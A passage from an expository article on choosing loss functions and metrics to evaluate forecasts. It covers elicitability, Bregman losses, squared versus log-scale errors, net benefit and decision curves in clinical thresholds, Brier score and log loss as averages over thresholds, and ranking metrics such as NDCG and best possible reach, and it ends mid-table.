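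A summary is elicitable if at least one loss is strictly consistent for it, meaning that the summary is the only report that minimizes the expected loss. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance isn't. Suppose some loss were strictly consistent for the variance. If one machine always produces 0 and another always produces 10, each has a variance of 0, so the best report for either would be 0. If a fair coin toss decides which machine to use, the expected loss of any report is the average of its expected losses for the two machines, so 0 would still be best. But the variance is now 25, so no such loss can exist.

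Gneiting uses the same kind of argument to show that conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the outcomes in the worst few per cent of cases, isn't elicitable either. No loss can rank models fairly on their predictions of it alone. Sometimes asking for a second number solves the problem. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021), in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*, explain that the variance is elicitable together with the mean. The two can be calculated from the means of Y and Y², and vice versa, and means are always elicitable.

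### Why losses for the mean can disagree

Deciding to predict the mean still leaves the whole Bregman family of losses to choose from. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, a loss is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, and φ′ is its slope. If you draw the graph and its tangent at the prediction x, the loss is the height of the graph above the tangent at the outcome y. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error.

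Taking expectations shows how much worse it is to predict x than to predict the mean:

E[S(x, Y)] − E[S(μ, Y)] = φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x) = S(x, μ)

This is never negative, because a convex curve never lies below its tangents. So the mean is the best prediction whatever φ is, but the penalty for predicting another value depends on φ.

Mean demand in the shop example is 8. If one model predicts 4 and another predicts 13, their penalties for missing the mean under squared error are 16 and 25, so the first model scores better. With φ(t) = t log t, the loss becomes y log(y/x) − y + x, which is half the Poisson deviance, a common loss for counts. The penalties are then 1.55 and 1.12, so the second model scores better.

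If the models had predicted 10 and 13, no such reversal would be possible. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* explains that when two forecasts lie on the same side of the true value, the nearer one has the better expected score under essentially any strictly consistent loss. But a test set has many cases, and a model that is nearer in some is often further off in others. The overall ranking then depends on how the loss weighs errors in some cases against errors in others.

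Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that every loss for the mean is a weighted sum of simple losses, and they work out the weights. Each simple loss corresponds to an investor who can pay a price θ for something that will turn out to be worth y, and who buys it if the prediction x is above θ. If x and y are on the same side of θ, the investor makes the right choice and the loss is 0. Otherwise the loss is the distance between y and θ, which is either money lost on a bad purchase or profit missed by refusing a good one. The weighted sum runs over all possible prices.

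Squared error gives all prices the same weight, while the Poisson loss gives a price of θ a weight proportional to 1/θ. Given the true mean of 8, an investor who relied on the prediction of 4 would wrongly refuse to buy at prices between 4 and 8, and one who relied on the prediction of 13 would wrongly buy at prices between 8 and 13. Squared error penalises the prediction of 13 more because the second range is wider, but the Poisson loss gives the prices in that range less weight.

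If one model does at least as well as another at every price, then no loss for the mean can rank it lower. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) notes that checking every price is easier than checking every Bregman loss, and that a plot called a Murphy diagram shows the whole comparison.

Because the ranking of imperfect models can change in this way, Patton concludes that naming the summary, Gneiting's second option, is generally not enough and that forecasters should know the exact loss.

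This is sound advice when the models are imperfect, as they nearly always are. Naming the summary is still useful because it rules out losses under which even a perfectly informed forecaster would do better by reporting something else. The real data in Patton's paper are weaker evidence than the simulations. None of the differences between the consensus inflation forecasts was statistically significant, so the changes in rank could be due to chance.

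*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) finds an exception for forecasts of shares that add up to 1. For one type of average, based on a curved geometry, all consistent losses rank any two forecasters the same way if there are at least three categories. For the ordinary mean of the shares, the ranking can still depend on the loss.

### When squared error is the right loss

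Squared error is the obvious choice if the loss from an error grows with the square of its size. A quick test is to ask whether one error of 10 is as bad as a hundred errors of 1. It isn't for the shop, because being ten units short costs only ten times as much as being one unit short. The answer is more likely to be yes when someone is adjusting a setting that has a best value, such as the dose of an additive, and the loss changes smoothly on either side of it. Near the best value, such a loss is nearly flat and usually grows roughly with the square of the distance from it.

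Another good reason to predict means is that somebody will add up the predictions, since the expected total is always the sum of the expected values, even when the outcomes depend on each other. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, recommend choosing which summary to predict according to the business goal. In their main example, they predict the mean cost of 82,017 workers' compensation claims. The costs are very skewed, with a mean much higher than the median. An insurer can average the predicted means to estimate the expected cost per claim for the whole portfolio, but if it set premiums by predicted medians, it would collect far too little.

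Medians and other quantiles do not add up in this way. For a chain of 100 shops like the one above, expected total demand is 800, but the medians sum to 0. If each shop ordered its 80% quantile, the chain would hold 1,000 units. If demand is independent across shops, a central warehouse supplying them all would need only about 920 units to have an 80% chance of meeting total demand. A model that predicts each shop's best order well may therefore not suit the warehouse.

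The need for a sum justifies using a loss for the mean, but that loss need not be squared error. Savage showed that, up to a constant multiplier, squared error is the only symmetric Bregman loss and the only one that depends just on the difference between prediction and outcome. So it is the right loss for someone who wants the mean and thinks that predicting 5 too many is as bad as predicting 5 too few, whatever the level. If the ratio of outcome to prediction matters instead, Patton notes that only one Bregman loss depends on that ratio alone. This loss, called QLIKE, is y/x − log(y/x) − 1, where the outcome y and the prediction x must both be positive. Forecasters of financial volatility often use it, and Gneiting cites research that recommends it for that purpose because statistical tests based on it are better at detecting real differences between forecasts.

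Squared error also has a statistical justification. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) explains that it corresponds to the log-likelihood of a normal distribution with a known variance. If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, comparing models by squared error amounts to comparing how probable they made the data. This justification does not fit demand of 0, 10 or 50, which is far from a bell curve.

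### Where squared error misleads

A few large errors can make up most of the total squared error. When the shop predicts the mean of 8, the 10% of weeks with a demand of 50 account for 82% of the expected squared error, compared with 44% of the expected absolute error. The result of a short test can therefore depend on whether it includes such a week. There is a 12% chance that a 20-week test includes none, in which case a model that always predicts 0 will usually beat one that predicts the true mean.

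Squared error gives large errors extra weight, and whether that is a fault depends on how much harm they do. An energy company that might go bankrupt after badly underestimating demand for one week would want that week to dominate the score. But if an outlier is a recording mistake, or if the harm from an error stops growing beyond some point, squared error gives it too much weight. Squared error also favours cautious predictions over bold ones when the outcome is uncertain, which can reward a model for shrinking its ratings towards the middle.

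Gneiting shows that multiplying each squared error by that week's demand, to give busy weeks more weight, changes the best prediction from E[Y] to E[Y²]/E[Y]. For the shop, this is 280/8 = 35, more than four times mean demand, so a model could get the best score by predicting far too much every week. Weights that depend only on what people knew beforehand, such as the size of the shop, don't change the best prediction.

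Changing the units of only some items can also change which model has the lower total squared error. Rescaling every item by the same factor doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every loss by the same number. Suppose model A is off by 6 bottles of water but exactly right about rice, while model B is exactly right about water but off by 3 sacks of rice. Their total squared errors are 36 and 9, so B wins. If the shop counts water in crates of 12 instead, A's error is half a crate, its total is 0.25, and A wins. Adding squared errors across different products makes sense only after converting them to a common scale that reflects what the errors cost.

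People often take logarithms to stop the largest values from dominating, but with squared error this also changes what a model should predict. In *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) prove that the best prediction under (log x − log y)² is exp(E[log Y]), the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the outcome is uncertain. Zero has no logarithm, so people often add 1 to every value first. The shop's best prediction is then about 2 instead of 8. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 lowers it to about 0.6, so the choice of constant can change the best prediction by a factor of three. None of these log-based predictions is suitable for adding up.

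Taking logarithms preserves the order of the possible outcomes, so any quantile of the logarithm, such as the median, is the logarithm of the same quantile. The best prediction under absolute error is therefore the same on the original and log scales, but the ranking of imperfect models can still change, because errors at low values count for more on the log scale.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, compared two ways of scoring models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They calculated the weighted interval score, an extension of absolute error, on the original counts and again after adding 1 and taking logarithms. The ranking of models differed between the two scales, whether they grouped the results by date, location or type of target. The log scale penalised models more for missing the start of a wave and less for failing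 to predict the fall after a peak.

Bosse and colleagues argue for scoring forecasts on the log scale because epidemics grow exponentially. If a forecaster gets the daily growth rate wrong by 0.05, then after two weeks the absolute error in the number of cases is only half as large when the rate was too low as when it was too high. On the log scale, the two mistakes count equally, and the error measures how well the forecaster predicted growth. Scores on the original counts mostly reflect large countries and the peaks of waves. Some researchers consider this an advantage because those situations matter most for public health. A hospital planner has good reason to agree, since being short of 500 beds is worse than being short of 5, even if the relative error is the same. The log scale is more useful to an official watching for the start of the next wave. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting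 scores on the log scale alongside scores on the original counts.

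## When a prediction triggers a yes-or-no action

Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy when a patient's predicted risk of cancer is high enough. The patient may get the same biopsy whether the model predicts 30% or 60%. An error in the prediction matters only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the threshold where the best action changes. That threshold depends on how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

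### From two costs to a threshold

Let C_FP be the extra harm from a false alarm (treating somebody who isn't ill) and C_FN the extra harm from a miss (not treating somebody who is), each compared with the right decision for the same person. C_FN therefore already subtracts the side effects that treatment would have caused an ill patient.

If the probability of illness is p, treating has an expected loss of (1 − p) · C_FP and not treating has an expected loss of p · C_FN. Treating is therefore better when

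(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN, or equivalently p > c, where c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, c is 1/10, and the doctor should treat anybody whose risk is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, c is 1/2. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. How common the illness is affects each patient's p but not the threshold.

The formula also gives the cost ratio that a threshold implies. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Guidelines often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians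 from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one at 5% and up to 1.5 at 40%.

A common method picks the threshold without weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm. It maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of ill patients whom the test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears). Van Calster and colleagues object that this implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. If one patient in ten is ill, the method would ideally set the threshold at 10% whether the treatment was a vitamin pill or major surgery.

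### Two tests and a break-even ratio

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and must choose between two tests.

| | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 75 |
| Misses | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 160 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 93% |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 5 false alarms | 210 | 170 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms | 250 | 270 |

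P avoids 15 more misses than Q but produces 115 more false alarms. It is the better test only if a miss is worse than 115/15, or about 7.7, false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold below 11.5%. The clinic doesn't have to agree on an exact ratio, only on whether it is above or below 7.7.

The break-even ratio depends on how many of the patients are ill. If only 20 of the 1,000 were ill and each test kept its sensitivity and specificity, P would avoid 3 misses and cause about 125 extra false alarms, a break-even ratio of about 42. A test that suits a specialist clinic may therefore be a poor choice for screening the general population.

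This calculation assumes that each test gives a fixed yes or no. If a model gives probabilities instead, a different cost ratio means a different threshold, which changes the numbers of misses and false alarms. The evaluator then has to recount them at every threshold of interest.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually do this with net benefit, which expresses the result in ill patients found. With n patients, TP ill patients correctly flagged and FP false alarms, the net benefit at threshold c is

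NB(c) = TP/n − (FP/n) · c/(1 − c)

The factor c/(1 − c) equals C_FP/C_FN, so it converts false alarms into an equally bad number of misses. At a threshold of 0.1, nine false alarms cancel out one ill patient found:

- Test P: 0.090 − 0.160/9 = 0.0722
- Test Q: 0.075 − 0.045/9 = 0.0700

P's advantage is equivalent to finding 2.2 more ill patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that at any one threshold, net benefit and expected loss rank models in the same order.

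Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that users might reasonably have. It also plots two policies that need no model, treating everybody and treating nobody, the second of which always has a net benefit of zero. Some points on the curves for the two tests would be as follows.

| Threshold | Test P | Test Q | Treat everybody | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0884 | 0.0745 | 0.0909 | Treat everybody |
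| 2% | 0.0867 | 0.0741 | 0.0816 | P |
| 10% | 0.0722 | 0.0700 | 0.0000 | P |
| 20% | 0.0500 | 0.0638 | −0.1250 | Q |
| 40% | −0.0167 | 0.0450 | −0.5000 | Q |

At a threshold of 1%, the clinic would do better to skip the tests and treat everybody. At 40%, P does more harm than treating nobody, because it causes many false alarms and each counts for two-thirds of a miss. Comparing only the two tests would not reveal either fact. In the curves that Van Calster and colleagues drew for ADNEX, the model beat both treating everybody and treating nobody at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

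### Why accuracy and F1 favour the other test

Q is more accurate than P, at 93% against 83%. But accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas P was the better test when a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm. Treating nobody would be right for 90% of patients, so by accuracy P is worse than no test at all.

The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of misses. Misses and false alarms again have the same effect, and Q scores higher, 0.68 against 0.51. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found the same conflict in a cancer detection scenario where missing a cancer could be fatal. F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity, while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive test.

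A rare illness is no reason to use a score that ignores costs, such as F1. People often switch to F1 when an illness is rare because a useless model can then have high accuracy, but Van Calster and colleagues reply that the cost ratio depends on the decision, not on how common the illness is.

Accuracy can even fall when the predicted probabilities improve. In a validation study of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX had predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities and applied the 10% threshold again. The corrected model flagged 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones. When a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, this is a slight improvement, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444. But accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. Both scores are improper at this threshold, meaning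 that a model with wrong probabilities can have a better expected score than one with the right probabilities.

Net benefit treats the predicted probabilities as correct. A related measure, expected cost, lets the evaluator find the threshold that works best on the test data. With a cost ratio of nine, the best threshold was 6% for the original ADNEX and 15% for the corrected version, and both had the same expected cost. Expected cost is informative if a hospital will adjust the threshold to its own patients, but net benefit is the better guide if doctors will apply the 10% rule.

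The final version of this guidance appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It assesses 32 measures by whether they are proper and whether they either stick to statistical performance or account for costs correctly. Seventeen meet both criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither. The guidance considers four items essential to report:

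- the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a random ill patient a higher risk than a random healthy one;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the illness.

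Each item on the list can reveal problems that the others miss. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no patient would then reach the 10% threshold. The list omits the Brier score and log loss, but Van Calster and colleagues wrote mainly about validating a single model, and they say that such scores are more useful for comparing models.

Machine learning researchers often don't follow this advice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. Papers at CHIL, a health conference, most often used AUROC. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scores such as the Brier score.

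### Common scores as averages over thresholds

Net benefit requires a threshold, which a developer may not be able to choose without knowing who will use the model. The developer can instead average the loss over many possible users. As described earlier, the Brier score, log loss and accuracy all do this, with different weights on c.

A short calculation confirms the weights. Scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, and suppose that each user acts when the predicted probability p is above their own c. If the patient turns out to be ill, everybody with a threshold above p has missed the case. With equal weight on all thresholds, their losses add up to

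∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

If the patient turns out to be healthy, everybody with a threshold below p has raised a false alarm, and their losses add up to

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

The Brier score is (1 − p)² in the first case and p² in the second, so it is exactly twice the average loss. (Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of 2, which makes no difference to any ranking.) With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the same integrals become

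∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −log p and ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −log(1 − p)

which is log loss. For accuracy, only the user with c = 0.5 counts. Both mistakes cost that user 0.5, so doubling the average loss gives the share of wrong decisions.

To apply these scores to tests P and Q, we can replace each test result with the share of patients with that result who are ill. This share is 36% for P and 62.5% for Q after a positive result, and 1.3% for P and 2.8% for Q after a negative one. The Brier score is then 0.067 for P and 0.052 for Q, and log loss is 0.216 for P and 0.193 for Q. Q does better on both scores, although a clinic with a threshold of 10% should prefer P.

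Q scores better because it leads to lower losses over a wider range of thresholds. P is better for thresholds between 1.3% and 11.5%, and Q is better between 11.5% and 62.5%, a range five times as wide. Outside those ranges, both tests lead to the same action. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives more weight to low thresholds, which narrows Q's lead but doesn't reverse it.

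Flores and colleagues note that log loss weights thresholds equally on the scale of log odds, log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the threshold. Thresholds between 0.1% and 1% therefore get more total weight than those between 5% and 20%. This could suit a warning system for rare disasters, where a miss may be hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm, but it makes less sense for a surgeon who would never operate at a risk of 1%.

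For a calibrated model, AUROC is also an average over thresholds, but the weights come from the model's predictions, so two models may have different weights on the same patients. The statistician David Hand objected to this in 2009 because how bad it is to miss a cancer shouldn't depend on which model someone is testing.

### Averaging over plausible thresholds only

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) compared tests and models in four common clinical scenarios and found that the Brier score ranked them inappropriately in each. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism that the score includes thresholds no clinician would consider, so they average only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b.

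The Brier score ranks models by their average loss over thresholds between a and b, with equal weight on each threshold, if we first replace every predicted probability below a with a and every one above b with b. If the clinic's threshold is between 5% and 10%, P scores 0.0854 and Q scores 0.0859, so P now does better. The scores are close because limiting the predictions adds the same amount to both, and even a perfect test would score 0.0833. Q's loss above that amount is about 25% higher than P's.

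Flores and colleagues tried this on a real case where the threshold is disputed. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but the risk threshold for doing so varies across guidelines and studies, with values of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers used data from a US screening consortium to compare two logistic regression models and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They modified one XGBoost version to focus on the 2% threshold during training.

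| Measure (lower is better) | Other three models | Modified XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Brier score for thresholds of 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The modified model was clearly the worst over all thresholds but the best over the range that doctors were debating, and it remained the best there when the limits of that range were changed moderately. Someone who selected models by the ordinary Brier score would therefore have discarded the most useful one. Because this is a single dataset and the model was built for that range, we can't tell from this example how often such reversals happen.

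A restricted score can't distinguish between predictions of 10% and 90% if both are above the range, so it would be a poor choice if someone might later use the same model for a different treatment.

### Decision-alignment and prior-weighted metrics

The exact definition of decision-alignment from Schneider and colleagues uses the same kind of average. Let U_θ(f, y) be the usefulness of acting on the predictions f when the outcomes are y, where θ identifies the decision. For yes-or-no actions, θ is the threshold c and the usefulness is minus the average cost. A metric M, with lower values being better, is decision-aligned if there are nonnegative weights π(θ), not all zero, and a strictly increasing function h for each set of outcomes such that

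h(M(f, y)) = −∫ U_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ for all predictions f

The function h lets the metric have a different scale from the weighted loss. The integrals above show that the Brier score, log loss and accuracy pass this test for yes-or-no actions, though accuracy puts all the weight on one point.

No weighting of thresholds can reproduce expected calibration error, because the effect of changing one prediction depends on the others in its group. Suppose one group contains all predictions between 0.4 and 0.6, and only two patients are in it: Anna, who is ill, and Ben, who isn't. Half of the group is ill, so its calibration error is the distance between the average prediction and 0.5. If Anna's prediction rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and Ben's is 0.45, the average moves from 0.45 to 0.50 and the error disappears. If Ben's is 0.55, the average moves from 0.50 to 0.55 and an error appears. But for a doctor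 with a threshold of 0.5, the change is an improvement in both cases, because Anna now gets treated and nothing changes for Ben.

Calibration error can also be zero for a useless model. A model that predicted a 10% risk for all 1,000 of the clinic's patients would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the doctors no reason to treat one patient differently from another.

As an alternative, Schneider and colleagues propose prior-weighted utility metrics. The evaluator chooses a family of decisions, states a plausible weighting over them, called a prior, and uses the weighted loss as the metric. For yes-or-no actions, they weight c by a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which is proportional to c(1 − c)⁹. The distribution peaks at c = 0.1 and has a median of about 0.15, where a miss is 5.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Over the middle 90% of the distribution, a miss is from about 1.7 to 29 times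 as bad.

They tested the metrics with ten types of model on five datasets, repeating the procedure 100 times. Each time, they ranked the models by a metric and by their usefulness in yes-or-no decisions, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The medians were as follows.

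| Dataset | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The prior-weighted metric came first on every dataset, but it had an advantage because the decisions in the test came from the same Beta distribution as its weights. Schneider and colleagues therefore also moved the peak of the decisions' distribution to 20%, 50% and 90% without changing the metric. The metric's agreement with usefulness fell only slightly, and it remained among the best even at 90%. It also did best in a study of credit approval, where costs varied by customer and, in one of the two datasets, the thresholds differed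 greatly from those the prior assumed.

A plausible prior can still give the wrong answer for a particular user. Under the Beta weighting, test Q scores better than test P because about 63% of the weight lies above the break-even threshold of 11.5%. But a clinic with a threshold of 10% should choose P, even though the prior peaks at 10%. If the threshold is known, net benefit at that threshold is the better measure.

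### Are the usual weightings pathological?

Schneider and colleagues call a weighting pathological if it puts all the weight on one point (accuracy), spreads it evenly (the Brier score), or puts unlimited weight on extremes where the decision is trivial (log loss).

The criticism of accuracy is hard to dispute unless false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, but the criticism of log loss is weaker than it sounds. The weight log loss gives to a decision threshold c grows without limit as c approaches zero, but the penalty for a false alarm is almost zero there, so most predictions add little to the score at that end. Extreme thresholds matter mainly when a model gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. If an ill patient had a predicted risk of 0.1%, a third of the log loss would come from users with thresholds below 1%, which is a fault only if nobody uses thresholds that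 low.

The best argument for using the Brier score is that the users may be unknown. The score is also strictly proper, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains, and the experiments give it some support. On the five datasets, its median agreement with usefulness was between 0.45 and 0.72, which means that it ranked roughly 73% to 86% of model pairs correctly. In another experiment, with more than two classes, it did as well as the prior-weighted metric.

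But an even weighting isn't neutral, because it depends on the scale. Weighting all values of c evenly gives the Brier score, while an even weighting over the log of the odds gives log loss. Either could be used to represent ignorance about the users, yet the two can rank the same models differently. And people usually know something about the users, as in the earlier example of a cancer clinic.

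"Pathological" is therefore too strong as a general verdict, and Schneider and colleagues' own recommendations are milder. They want researchers to keep reporting the conventional scores and add prior-weighted metrics for at least two kinds of decision. They also want researchers to state the prior openly, because someone could otherwise choose one that makes a favoured model look best.

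## When predictions are used to pick or order items

A doctor with a fixed risk threshold can decide about each patient separately, but an agency with staff for only two of six sites has to choose among them. Only the order of the predictions affects that choice, so it seems natural to score the order and ignore the predicted values. Several losses do this, but they penalize different ordering mistakes, so the choice of loss can change which model scores best.

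### Counting pairs in the wrong order

The simplest method compares items two at a time. Take a pair in which item i has a higher true value than item j. The loss is 0 if the model also predicts more for i, 1 if it predicts more for j, and ½ if it predicts the same for both. The pairwise ranking error rate is the average over the N pairs with different true values:

error rate = (1/N) Σ [ 1(ŷᵢ < ŷⱼ) + ½ · 1(ŷᵢ = ŷⱼ) ], summed over pairs with yᵢ > yⱼ

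Here y is the true value, ŷ is the prediction, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect order scores 0, a completely reversed order scores 1, and a model that predicts the same value for everything scores 0.5. If items compete only within groups, such as sites in the same year, only pairs within a group should count. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' ratings with those of experts, averaging within each group and then over the groups.

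The six sites form 15 pairs. Model A misorders one pair, sites 2 and 3, so its error rate is 1/15, or 0.07. Model C reverses the bottom four sites, which misorders six pairs, so its error rate is 6/15, or 0.40.

Kendall's τ and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can both be calculated from the pairwise error rate. If no two items have the same true value, Kendall's τ equals 1 minus twice the error rate, so it is 0.87 for A and 0.20 for C. For yes-or-no outcomes, the only pairs with different true values are those with one yes and one no. Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, write the AUROC loss as the error rate over these pairs, with ties again counting as half, so the AUROC is 1 minus the pairwise error rate.

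The basic error rate counts all swaps equally, so ranking a site with one person above a site with ten adds as much loss as ranking it above a site with two. Cooper and colleagues instead multiply the loss for each pair by the true difference, yᵢ − yⱼ, and still divide by the number of pairs. They do this because a narrow preference matters less and is also more likely to be noise. If experts rated two items 0.45 and 0.43, the loss for that pair is 0.02 if a model reverses them and 0.01 if it ties them.

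A misorders one pair, the sites with 9 and 4 people, so its weighted error is 5/15, or 0.33. C misorders six pairs, whose differences of 1, 2 or 3 people add up to 10, so its weighted error is 10/15, or 0.67. C's weighted error is twice A's, whereas its basic rate is six times A's. Unlike the basic rate, the weighted error has a unit, here people per pair, and its maximum depends on the data. For these six sites the maximum is 4.47, which results from reversing the whole order.

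### Scoring the top of the list

If one can act on only k items, one can ignore the order of the rest. Let S be the k items with the highest predictions.

Precision at k is the share of the chosen items that are relevant, where rᵢ is 1 for a relevant item and 0 for any other:

precision at k = (1/k) Σ rᵢ, summed over the items in S

Best possible reach (BPR) uses the amounts:

BPR = (Σ yᵢ over the items in S) / (Σ yᵢ over the best k items in hindsight)

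Both are better when higher, so the corresponding losses are 1 minus precision and 1 minus BPR. (Recommender researchers also use the abbreviation BPR for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, an unrelated training loss.)

Precision depends on how "relevant" is defined, and the definition can hide the mistake the agency cares about. If a relevant site has at least five people in need, A's choice of sites 1 and 3 has a precision of 0.5. If the threshold is four, its precision is 1, although the agency still reaches 14 people instead of 19.

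Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is a compromise between scoring the whole order and scoring only the top. It adds up the value of every item but divides each value by a number that grows with the item's position in the model's list:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(1 + rankᵢ)

The first item counts in full, the second for 63% of its value, the third for 50% and the sixth for 36%. Dividing the DCG by that of the ideal order gives normalised DCG, or NDCG, which has a maximum of 1. NDCG@k counts only the first k items. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) gives the gain as gᵢ = 2^rᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a relevant item and 0 for an irrelevant one. Applied to raw counts, this formula would make a site with ten people worth twice as much as one with nine, so the figures below use the number of people as the gain.

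| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE (lower is better) | 3.33 | 35.2 | 3.33 |
| Pairwise ranking error rate (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Weighted pairwise error (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| NDCG, whole list (higher is better) | 0.967 | 1 | 0.976 |
| NDCG@2 (higher is better) | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision at 2, relevant = five or more people (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
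| BPR at 2 (higher is better) | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |

Model A orders the sites better than C, but C is better for choosing two. The models tie on MSE, so someone who replaced it with the pairwise error rate because "only the ranking matters" would go from a tie to choosing A, the wrong model. A rank-based loss does not necessarily focus on the items that matter. The pairwise error rate gives a mistake between the fifth and sixth sites the same weight as one between the second and third, and long lists have far more pairs in the tail than at the top. With 1,000 items and room for 10, more than 98% of pairs lie entirely outside the true top 10, and their order doesn't affect the best choice as long as the model keeps them below the cut.

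NDCG over the whole list gives C a very small lead. That lead comes from the discount, a convention the agency did not choose. The discount counts the third item at half its value, but an agency that visits only two sites gets nothing from it. The discount makes more sense for search results, where readers may stop at any point and fewer reach each later position.

### The budget is part of the loss

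C's advantage exists only because the agency has staff for exactly two sites. With any other number, A does at least as well.

| Number of sites visited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, Model A | 1 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BPR, Model C | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

If the agency doesn't yet know its budget, it can average the scores over the possible budgets. With equal weight on one to five sites, A scores 0.95 and C scores 0.92. If the agency will have staff for either two or three sites, A misses five people when there are two and C misses three when there are three, so C is better only if the chance of having staff for just two is above 3/8.

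Schneider and colleagues likewise build their prior-weighted metric for top-k selection as a weighted average of precision over values of k. They prove that no such weighting can reproduce log loss, the Brier score or expected calibration error. The same is true of MSE. Model B chooses the same sites as a perfect model for every k, so any metric that ranks models by the usefulness of their choices must give both the same score, but MSE is 35.2 for Model B and 0 for the perfect model. Similarly, halving every probability in a yes-or-no forecast changes its Brier score and log loss without changing which items are selected.

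In these experiments, most common metrics ranked models in an order that had little or no relation to their usefulness for top-k selection. The regression results are weaker evidence against MSE than they appear, because they assume the cautious chooser described earlier, whose penalty for uncertainty depends on the model's own predicted variance. A model can therefore appear more useful by predicting a lower variance, which has no effect on MSE. The experiments with yes-or-no outcomes don't have this problem.

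### Why the predicted mean may not give the best ranking

Sorting items requires turning each item's forecast distribution into a single score. Heuton and colleagues show that the mean, the obvious choice, can be a bad one if BPR is the measure of success. Their example has nine sites with known true probabilities, three of each of the following types.

| Type of site | Events in a period | Mean |
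|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 7 | 7 |
| Frequent | 10 with probability 65%, otherwise 0 | 6.5 |
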